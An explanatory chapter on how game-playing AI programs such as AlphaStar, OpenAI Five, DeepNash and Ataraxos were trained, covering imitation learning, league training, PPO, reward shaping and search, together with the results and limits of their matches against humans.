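StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard, keeps recordings of online games, called replays. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced a research version of the game, suggested using replays as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

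AlphaStar's first stage was therefore imitation learning. DeepMind took 971,000 replays from players in the top 22% and trained one network per race to predict each command from everything the player had seen so far. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. On Blizzard's rating system, the imitation networks ranked above 84% of human players before any self-play.

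The team also gave the network a summary of the human's strategy in each game. The summary listed the build order (the first 20 units and buildings) and what else the player had produced by the end. This let a single network learn many strategies and carry out whichever one the summary described. The team blanked out the summary 10% of the time so that the network could also play without one.

DeepMind continued to use the summaries in self-play, drawing them from human games and giving AlphaStar a small extra reward for following them. For build orders, this reward depended on the edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one list into another. If the human built two workers and then a barracks, and the program built one worker and then a barracks, the distance is 1. Each extra reward applied only a quarter of the time, so the program also practiced playing just to win. *AI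 in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that human experience is especially useful early in a game, when there is little fighting to learn from. In its games against people, AlphaStar received no summary and chose its own strategy.

### A penalty for leaving human play

A program that starts from human play can still stop exploring human strategies, because training on results quickly favours whatever wins at the moment. Throughout self-play, AlphaStar's training therefore penalised it when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.

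The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If h(a) is the imitation network's probability for action *a* and p(a) is the current program's, the divergence is

D = Σ h(a) × log(h(a) / p(a)), summed over all actions a.

In an invented example with two actions, the imitation network builds a second base 80% of the time and aircraft 20% of the time.

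| Program builds a second base | Program builds aircraft | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.09 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.30 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.74 |

In the third row, the calculation is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.98) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.02) = -0.16 + 0.46 = 0.30. Moderate changes in the probabilities add little to the divergence, but each further tenfold cut in the probability of aircraft adds nearly 0.46, and never choosing aircraft would make the divergence infinite. Swapping the two sets of probabilities changes the numbers, but the divergence is still zero only when the two sets match. The program can still depart from human play if that wins enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

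A small experiment in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) fits this account. Of three StarCraft II programs that began with imitation, the one trained without the penalty developed the most unusual strategy. This is weak evidence, because the program played only against an easy built-in opponent. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) later used the same penalty during search to make a program play more like a human, which became important in Diplomacy.

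### Which command won the game?

In the reinforcement learning that followed, it was much harder than in Go to determine which actions had led to a win or loss, because each game involved thousands of commands and AlphaStar had no search to supply a separate training target for each one.

During training, AlphaStar's value network received both players' observations, so its estimates could reflect whether an attack was heading for a weak army or a strong one. In a test against fixed opponents, a version trained this way won 82% of its games, compared with 22% for a version whose value network received only one player's observations. The policy network never received the opponent's observations, and AlphaStar didn't need the value network in matches against people.

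The other aid was a learning rule that keeps later mistakes from counting against earlier decisions. Suppose the program builds a good army and then wastes it. The rule replaces what happened after the bad decision with the value the program had estimated at that point, so the decision to build the army still gets credit for leading to a promising position. Adding this rule raised the win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

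### The league

Programs that play only the latest copy of themselves tend to forget how to beat older copies. DeepMind found that even fictitious play, in which a program plays against all its past versions, did not produce strong StarCraft players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, compares the solution to practising with friends, who don't need to beat everybody as long as they find the flaws in the player's game.

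DeepMind trained twelve programs at once, in a group called the league. Three were main agents, one for each race, and these became AlphaStar's final players. The other nine, called exploiters, were used only to train the main agents. At intervals, each program added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end the league held almost 900 copies.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
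|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | One another and past players | The main agents | Past players of every type |
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find flaws in the main agents | Find flaws shared by the whole league |
| Reset to the imitation network | Never | Whenever a copy joins the league | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

A main exploiter added a copy of itself to the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it ran out of time. Resetting the exploiter afterwards encouraged it to look for a different weakness instead of refining the one it had found. If an exploiter was losing badly, it practised partly against earlier versions of the main agents, much as KataGo's attacker started against weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

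Main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players. The remaining 15% went to past main exploiters and to old opponents they had forgotten how to beat. When choosing among past players, the league gave each opponent a weight based on *x*, the learner's current win rate against it. The standard weight was (1 - x) raised to some power, which favours the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the weight was x(1 - x), which favours close matches. With three possible opponents and a power of 2, the chances of meeting each would be:

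| Learner's win rate | Fictitious play | Hardest opponents | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The weight x(1 - x) is proportional to the slope of the Elo curve, so it favours the most informative opponents. A program that maximises its average win rate can ignore one rare strategy that always beats it. Favouring the hardest opponents counters this by making the program play against that strategy more often.

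Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles of three players in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Exploiters would appear in most cycles anyway because there were more of them in training, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while exploiters specialised.

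### Two versions, two sets of results

People often mix up the figures for two versions of AlphaStar. The first played the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch in December 2018, and DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. Vinyals and colleagues described the second in a *Nature* paper published in October 2019.

| | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Protoss | All three, with one network each |
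| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per program in training | 16 | 32 |
| Human opponents | Two professionals | Players on Blizzard's European server |
| Result | Won 10 of 10 | Grandmaster for all three races |

DeepMind reported up to 200 years of play for each program in the January league. The wins were impressive, but every game was Protoss against Protoss, and TLO played a different race professionally.

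Training the October version used 384 TPUs, 32 for each of twelve programs, which comes to about 46 chip-years over the 44 days. About 1,800 ordinary processors ran the game itself, with 16,000 matches in progress at a time for each program.

DeepMind tested this version anonymously against players who had agreed to take part. It won 25 of its last 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, in the same order. These ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players overall and in Grandmaster, the highest league, with every race.

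AlphaStar plays at a professional level, but it isn't superhuman in the way AlphaZero is. TLO, who helped DeepMind with the project, was rated about 6,336, higher than any of AlphaStar's ratings. Because the games were anonymous, opponents also couldn't study the program and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play, and MaNa said after the October result that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

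### Training without the human data

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar with parts missing. To limit the computation, they used one map, played only Protoss, trained for less time and usually left out the exploiters. On their Elo scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its elite opponent scores 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
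|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was weaker than the very easy opponent, a clear failure of self-play. Perhaps more surprisingly, self-play that started from good human play (third row) gained only 84 points over imitation, and the penalty then added another 380. Human games therefore helped mainly by continuing to guide exploration, rather than by giving the program a good starting point.

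The experiment doesn't show that human data is indispensable. Each version had only 10 billion steps of training, and the team didn't test other ways to fix failed exploration, such as the hand-made intermediate rewards that OpenAI used in the video game Dota 2. DeepMind's claim that a program would have "almost no chance" without prior knowledge is a reasonable judgement, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

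Removing the exploiters hurt performance less. Main agents trained alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The difference was larger when the team compared whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, with scores of 6%, 35% and 62%. This suggests that exploiters did more to remove weaknesses than to raise ordinary strength.

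A comparison of ways to choose opponents supports this:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copies only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest favoured | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copies, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The version trained by ordinary self-play was almost as strong as the mixture by Elo, but it could no longer beat some of its predecessors. All four versions used human data. Once that data had solved the problem of exploration, self-play worked quite well in StarCraft.

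### Was it just faster?

The January matches caused a long argument over whether AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions or just faster clicking. DeepMind reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and attributed its success to better decisions. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

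Average actions per minute don't show what the actions were for. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found from the replays that MaNa acted fastest early in a game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar acted fastest in battle. In 15 games between professionals, players peaked at about 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, measured over five seconds, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar exceeded 500 six times in its five games against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concludes that speed probably decided the matches, though he thinks this is harder to prove than many critics assumed.

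Imitation may have contributed to the problem. A critic whose argument Boing Boing relayed thought AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of clicking rapidly for no purpose and couldn't unlearn it. An action limit loose enough to allow those useless clicks also allows superhuman bursts of useful ones.

The other complaint was that the January program could see everything visible to its units at once, while a human sees one part of the map at a time and has to spend actions moving the camera. DeepMind trained a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game by exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so its loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

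For the October version, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar also reacted with a delay, partly because it decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. TLO approved the conditions as fair, although he was an author of the paper. AlphaStar kept some advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map.

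The ablations suggest that the program no longer relied on raw speed. Halving the action limit lowered its Elo only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that a faster program spends its training on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. These ratings come from games between programs, so they are only indirect evidence about play against humans, but they make speed a poor explanation for the Grandmaster result.

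### StarCraft without human data since 2019

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a StarCraft II program that reaches AlphaStar's level without human data. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for the game. *TStarBot-X* (2020) ran an AlphaStar-style league on 96 graphics processors, but its programs also started by imitating human play, and its exploiters returned to that imitation-trained starting point whenever they were reset.

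Recent successes without human games have come from other settings. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, describes a self-play program that wins 90% of its games against a built-in opponent in Warcraft III, a related strategy game. The opponent sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate, but it is still much easier to beat than a strong human. AlphaStar beat StarCraft II's built-in elite opponent in more than 90% of games after only its first training stage, in which it learned to imitate human play.

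Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a stronger result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their program beat the best human players of Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, without human data, hand-made rewards or a league. They avoided the exploration problem by starting the two sides only a few squares apart, where even random moves sometimes win, and gradually increasing the distance.

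## Dota 2: ten months of training and hand-made rewards

AlphaStar needed human games because random play almost never wins at StarCraft II. OpenAI Five, which the AI company OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, started from random play, without imitating human players. Its designers rewarded it for small successes during each game, such as collecting gold, and trained it for ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, under restricted rules.

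### 20,000 decisions per game

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, which has its own abilities, earns gold, buys equipment and fights the other team. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Players see only the area around their own team's units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and that the program acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per hero. A chess game takes about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. At each step, 8,000 to 80,000 actions are available, depending on the hero.

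Five copies of one network control the five heroes, and each copy receives an extra input that identifies its hero. Teammates therefore share conventions, and the game is in effect a contest between two sides with opposed interests, which is the kind of game that suits self-play best.

### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI Five used no tree search. It learned by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which refines the crude rule of making successful actions more likely. Recorded games show how well the policy that played them did, but they say less about a policy that has since changed a lot. One large correction based on a lucky batch of games can ruin a good policy, so PPO limits how far each batch can move it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a repeating cycle:

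1. The current policy plays for a while, and the program records what happened.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things went than its value network had expected.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.
4. The new policy plays, which produces fresh data.

The limit depends on the ratio *r* between an action's new probability and its probability when the program took it. Training maximises the average of

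min( r × A, clip(r, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. In an invented example, a hero retreats, an action that had a probability of 10%:

| Advantage | New probability | r × A | Clipped r × A | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 12% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 20% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
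| -2 | 5% | -1.0 | -1.6 | -1.6 |
| -2 | 20% | -4.0 | -2.4 | -4.0 |

If retreating was good, raising its probability to 12% increases the formula's value, but going on to 20% increases it no further. If retreating was bad, lowering its probability increases the value only down to 8%. The last row shows a change in the wrong direction, which the formula penalises in full.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and -0.39 without it. Researchers now use PPO on language models too, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to its clipped formula.

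OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so it wouldn't forget how to beat them. Each time it beat an older version, it became less likely to face that version again. It didn't train against exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league.

### Paying for progress

If the only reward were for the final result, training would have to divide the credit for it among about 100,000 decisions by five heroes. Most of those decisions barely affect who wins, so their effects are hard to detect among everything else that happens in a game.

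Discounting makes a distant result even fainter. Like MuZero in Atari, OpenAI Five multiplied future rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon, H = 0.133 / (1 - γ), where 0.133 seconds is the length of a step. A reward *t* seconds away then has a weight of about e^(-t/H). The horizon started at 60 seconds and eventually reached 840, which gives these weights:

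| Delay | H = 60 seconds | H = 840 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 10 minutes | 0.00005 | 0.49 |
| 40 minutes | Practically 0 | 0.06 |

Early in training, a win 40 minutes away had no noticeable effect on what the program learned. OpenAI therefore used reward shaping, which adds hand-chosen intermediate rewards to the final result. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
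|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | Hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | Hero |
| Dying | -1 | Hero |
| Losing the courier that carries items | -2 | Team |

The initial reward for destroying a barracks was larger than the reward for winning, but every reward except the one for the final result shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, destroying a barracks earned about 1.3. This kept the late game, when heroes are much stronger and earn more of everything, from dominating training. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that the two sides couldn't both gain by avoiding each other.

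Another setting, called team spirit (τ), determined how much heroes shared their rewards. Each hero received (1 - τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. If one hero earned 1 and the other four earned nothing, a τ of 0.3 gave that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while a τ of 1 gave everyone 0.2. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, because heroes learned basic skills faster when their rewards depended mostly on their own actions, and raised it to 1 during training.

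Shaping can teach a program to collect rewards instead of winning. Potential-based shaping guards against this by rewarding only changes in a score assigned to each situation, so a gain that the player later loses cancels out. OpenAI's rewards loosely followed this idea but lacked its guarantee. For example, a hero kept the reward for gold even after losing the gold. The shaped reward also didn't always track winning. When someone accidentally replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, the new version won about 55% of games against the old one, but its shaped reward hardly changed. Berner and colleagues think training missed this improvement because it hardly affected the reward.

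OpenAI also ran a small experiment that trained the program on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly, but it reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) found that training without hand-made rewards took about ten times as long and reached only semi-professional level.

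More recent work on Generals.io suggests that shaping mainly speeds up training. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), a program trained with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of games against one trained without it. Straka and colleagues trained a superhuman program without shaping. In smaller test runs, they found that shaping gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training but only 90 after 48. Their games averaged about 730 turns, though, compared with 20,000 steps in Dota 2.

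OpenAI Five learned to act for distant rewards. When the team resumed training a skilled version with longer horizons, its win rate rose, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks that could predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead from the program's internal state. They take this as evidence of planning, though the internal state may partly just reflect situations that usually lead to an attack.

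### A slow game, played many times at once

A chess or Go engine works out the effect of a move in nanoseconds. Dota 2 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and takes milliseconds to compute each frame, at 30 frames per second. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed, so a 45-minute game took about an hour and a half. This let the machines run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel, which increased the total amount of play.

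The program could therefore get more practice only by playing more games at once. In a post after the OG match, OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years per day of training. At half speed, that daily rate requires roughly 180,000 simultaneous games.

Long games also made the data stale. At first the machines sent in data only after a game had ended. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and corrections based on the old data were often useless or harmful. OpenAI switched to sending 34 seconds of play at a time. In small experiments, even data a few minutes old slowed learning considerably, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Adding enough machines to use eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times faster in early training.

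By the OG match, training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. This figure covers only the graphics processors (GPUs) that updated the network. Up to 1,536 of them ran at a time, and they accounted for about 30% of the cost. A similar number of GPUs chose the heroes' actions, and between 80,000 and 172,800 ordinary processors ran the games.

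### Surgery

Dota 2's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the map, heroes and items, whereas the rules of chess have stayed the same for centuries. OpenAI also kept giving the program more information and control over more of the game. Each change could alter the network's inputs or size, and retraining from scratch each time would have taken months.

The team instead transferred the trained network into a new one, a procedure they called surgery. Suppose part of the network computes 2 × health + 3 × gold, and the designers want to add the time until the next monsters appear. If the new input starts with a weight of zero, the output stays the same, and training can raise the weight if the information proves useful. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory layer, they used very small random weights, because zeros would have left the new units identical to one another. *Neural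 Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) later tested an automatic version of the procedure, which kept 98.7% of the weights after adding 12 inputs per hero.

Changes to the game itself were harder, because the old policy might be wrong for the new rules. When the team gave the program control over buybacks, which let a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately, it used them badly at first, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games full of misused buybacks. OpenAI learned to introduce such changes in a few training games and gradually extend them to all.

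Berner and colleagues performed over twenty surgeries in ten months. One of the last let them move to a new version of Dota 2 shortly before the OG match. To estimate how much surgery had saved, they trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch between May and July 2019, using the final code and game version. This took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days. Restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months at two months each, although the team concedes that they would then have made fewer changes.

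Rerun, trained with about a fifth of the computation, won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Surgery saved time during development, but it probably left OpenAI Five weaker than a fresh start would have. But Rerun benefited from a training setup that OpenAI had spent ten months working out.

### The results and the restrictions

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's main championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the team OG 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it.

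OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but the win rate without them is still 99.0%. The public games tested OpenAI Five for weaknesses more thoroughly than two games against OG could. However, nobody trained a program specifically to beat it, as researchers did to find KataGo's weakness.

The program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical human's 250. It also received all the available information at once, while people have to click around the map and menus to find it.

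The matches left out much of the normal game. Players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let one player control several units. Fixed scripts bought the program's items, set the order in which its heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier. In a comment on the 2018 LessWrong post *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a strong amateur player argued that the restrictions at the time removed much of the long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the opposing team.

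Limiting the pool to 17 heroes made choosing them much easier. It allowed 4,900,896 pairings of two teams, so OpenAI could calculate the program's estimated chance of winning for each pairing and search the results to pick heroes. All 117 heroes would allow about 2 × 10^16 pairings. Expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% in early training, but an attempt to train with up to 25 heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players before OpenAI ran out of time.

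### Scale or human knowledge?

OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for such long games. In its 2019 post, it concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale" and attributed the progress since The International to using eight times as much computation for training. It trained the program with PPO, an existing method, and the program learned its tactics without human demonstrations.

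The comparison with 2018 is imperfect, though, because OpenAI more than tripled the number of weights in the network days after The International and later added new information and actions. Rerun's success also shows that the amount of computation wasn't the only thing that mattered.

People who knew Dota 2 well also decided what to reward, wrote the item scripts and designed the practice. For example, they randomly weakened a powerful monster called Roshan so that the program could discover that killing it was worthwhile. OpenAI also made small use of human games, varying the items in training partly according to what people usually bought. OpenAI combined this knowledge with an enormous amount of practice, whereas *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) treats such knowledge as an alternative to more training and cites OpenAI Five as an example of how much practice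 is needed without it.

The evidence supports only the claim that an existing algorithm, with good intermediate rewards and enough practice, could reach championship level at a restricted version of Dota 2. OpenAI's claim was broader. Experiments that used only wins and losses as feedback suggest that the intermediate rewards sped up training but weren't necessary. In the five-player game, however, OpenAI stopped these experiments when the program was still far below professional level.

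## Stratego and Generals.io: self-play becomes cheap again

Two recent programs beat the best human players without learning from any human games. Ataraxos plays the board game Stratego, which hides far more information than poker does, and it cost less than $8,000 to train. Another program learned the strategy game Generals.io in a week on four GPUs. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed data centres, and their builders supplemented self-play with human games, a league or hand-made rewards. Those programs played StarCraft II and Dota 2, which both hide information and last a long time. The newer results suggest that neither feature makes such help necessary.

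### Forty hidden pieces

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board so that the opponent can see where the pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces and, with a few exceptions, the lower-ranked one leaves the board. The Spy, for example, is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the highest-ranked piece if it attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

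Stratego's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, far too many for a program to list them all, as poker programs do with possible hands. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that existing search methods could not handle the game, and their program, DeepMind's DeepNash, used no search.

### DeepNash: expert play at great expense

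Without search, DeepNash needed a learning rule that would not go round in circles. It used a penalty much like AlphaStar's, but the reference policy was an earlier version of the program instead of an imitation of humans. The rule repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. Each action *a* now earns its usual reward minus η × log(p(a) / p_ref(a)), where p(a) is its current probability, p_ref(a) is its probability under the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Whatever one player loses this way, the other gains.
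2. Train by self-play until the policy settles. The penalty damps the cycles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so at equilibrium both show heads half the time. The example starts with both players showing heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The paper gives the first round's result, and repeating the calculation gives the next two.

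| | Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| Round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| Round 3 | 48% | 50% |

Here the latest policy approaches equilibrium, whereas with regret matching only the average of all past policies does. This is useful with neural networks because averaging thousands of old networks is difficult. The proof applies to small games like this one, but in Stratego the network can only approximate each step.

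In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a board game website, and placed third in both the site's 2022 and all-time Stratego rankings. It had also learned to bluff without being rewarded for bluffing. In one game it chased a strong piece with a low-ranked Scout, as if the Scout were its highest-ranked piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy.

DeepNash's Gravon ranking overstates how good it was. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 people appear in its final 2022 ranking. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the top-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues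 built the rival program, Ataraxos, so they have an interest in the comparison, but these results are public. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes and played about 5.5 billion games. One of its developers recalled that training took two to three months, which would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

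### Ataraxos: large steps first, small steps later

Researchers at four American universities built Ataraxos. They published a first version of their paper in November 2025, and Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports that the study appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*.

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn from the results of self-play, using the clipped formula from proximal policy optimisation, the method behind OpenAI Five. Training also penalises the network that moves the pieces for changing its policy too much in a single update and for departing from random play.

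Each side keeps adjusting to the other, as Ann and Bob did in poker, and large corrections can make both swing from one extreme to the other. The second penalty reduces these swings by pulling the program towards random play. However, a strong pull also stops the program from playing its best moves often enough, so training has to weaken it. Large updates would then set off the swings again, so the updates have to shrink too.

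Ataraxos therefore reduces both together. At training iteration *t*, the weight of the penalty for moving away from random play is 0.05 / t^0.3. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, is 0.5 / t^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

| Iteration | Penalty weight | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 (about the end) | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

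Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but then lost the variety in its play, which hampered further learning and often made it easy to exploit.

### Guessing the pieces, then training once more

Ataraxos also searches before each move, which DeepNash's builders had thought impractical. It samples a few likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of considering every possible one. A belief network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. The network was trained on Ataraxos's self-play games, which record each piece's true identity.

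To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. The belief network produces a sample of possible arrangements. With 25 legal moves, for instance, it produces about 40.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the program makes the move and plays on for both sides, 40 moves in all. That comes to about 1,000 short continuations.
3. It averages the estimated values of the final positions, which gives each legal move *a* a score q(a) between -1 and 1.
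4. It treats these scores as if they had come from self-play and makes one more training update, which affects only the current decision.

The updated probability of each move is proportional to

[ e^q(a) × u(a)^0.002 × p(a)^0.02 ]^(1 / 0.022),

where p(a) is the network's probability for the move and u(a) is its probability under random play. Suppose there are two moves, equally likely under random play, and the network gives A 70% and B 30%. If the search scores A at 0.10 and B at 0.12, the probability of B rises to 53%. If it scores B at 0.20, the probability rises to 98%.

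The update keeps some of the network's original mixture when the scores are close. Without that, the search would have the same problem as ordinary lookahead in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues tested several versions:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network alone, without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
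| Search with no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

Search without the penalty was far worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the search finds moves that exploit the network's own quirks but don't work against other opponents. The belief network helped more modestly, and even crude guesses about the pieces gave some improvement. Elo is a rough measure in Stratego because good play involves a lot of randomness, but the rating in the last row is too low for that to explain it.

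### Twenty games against the best player

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

The series was a better test for weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time between games to prepare, and earned $100 for each win on top of his $1,000 fee. Still, one person has little chance of finding a flaw like KataGo's in 20 games, and Niemeijer had no program trained to look for one.

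Opponents noticed that Ataraxos made its pieces hard to identify from their movements and that it tried bluffs humans consider too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed the other side, which some players considered rude.

Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, plus four days on four more for the belief network. It played 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, at roughly a five-hundredth of the cost. It therefore learned more from each game, and each game cost about a fifteenth as much.

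The cost per game fell partly because of a new simulator that runs on GPUs and was designed to compute about 10 million moves per second. It saves memory by reconstructing old positions when they are needed for training, and it can restart from the middle of a game, which the search requires. The team also trained the network only on the quarter of moves after which the outlook differed most from the program's prediction. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more per game, which Sokota and colleagues can't yet explain.

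### The same method in other games

Barrage Stratego is a faster version with eight pieces per side. Ataraxos played 50-game series against three two-time world champions, at first without search because the belief network was still training:

| Opponent | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
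| Pim Niemeijer | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Self-play without search was therefore enough to match or beat top humans in Barrage. Search improved the result against Niemeijer, though two series of 50 games are too short to measure the gain precisely.

Sokota and colleagues also trained versions of Ataraxos for two card games. In dou dizhu, where one player competes against a team of two, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, over 10,000 deals. It didn't play against humans, so the result shows only that it is the strongest of the programs tested.

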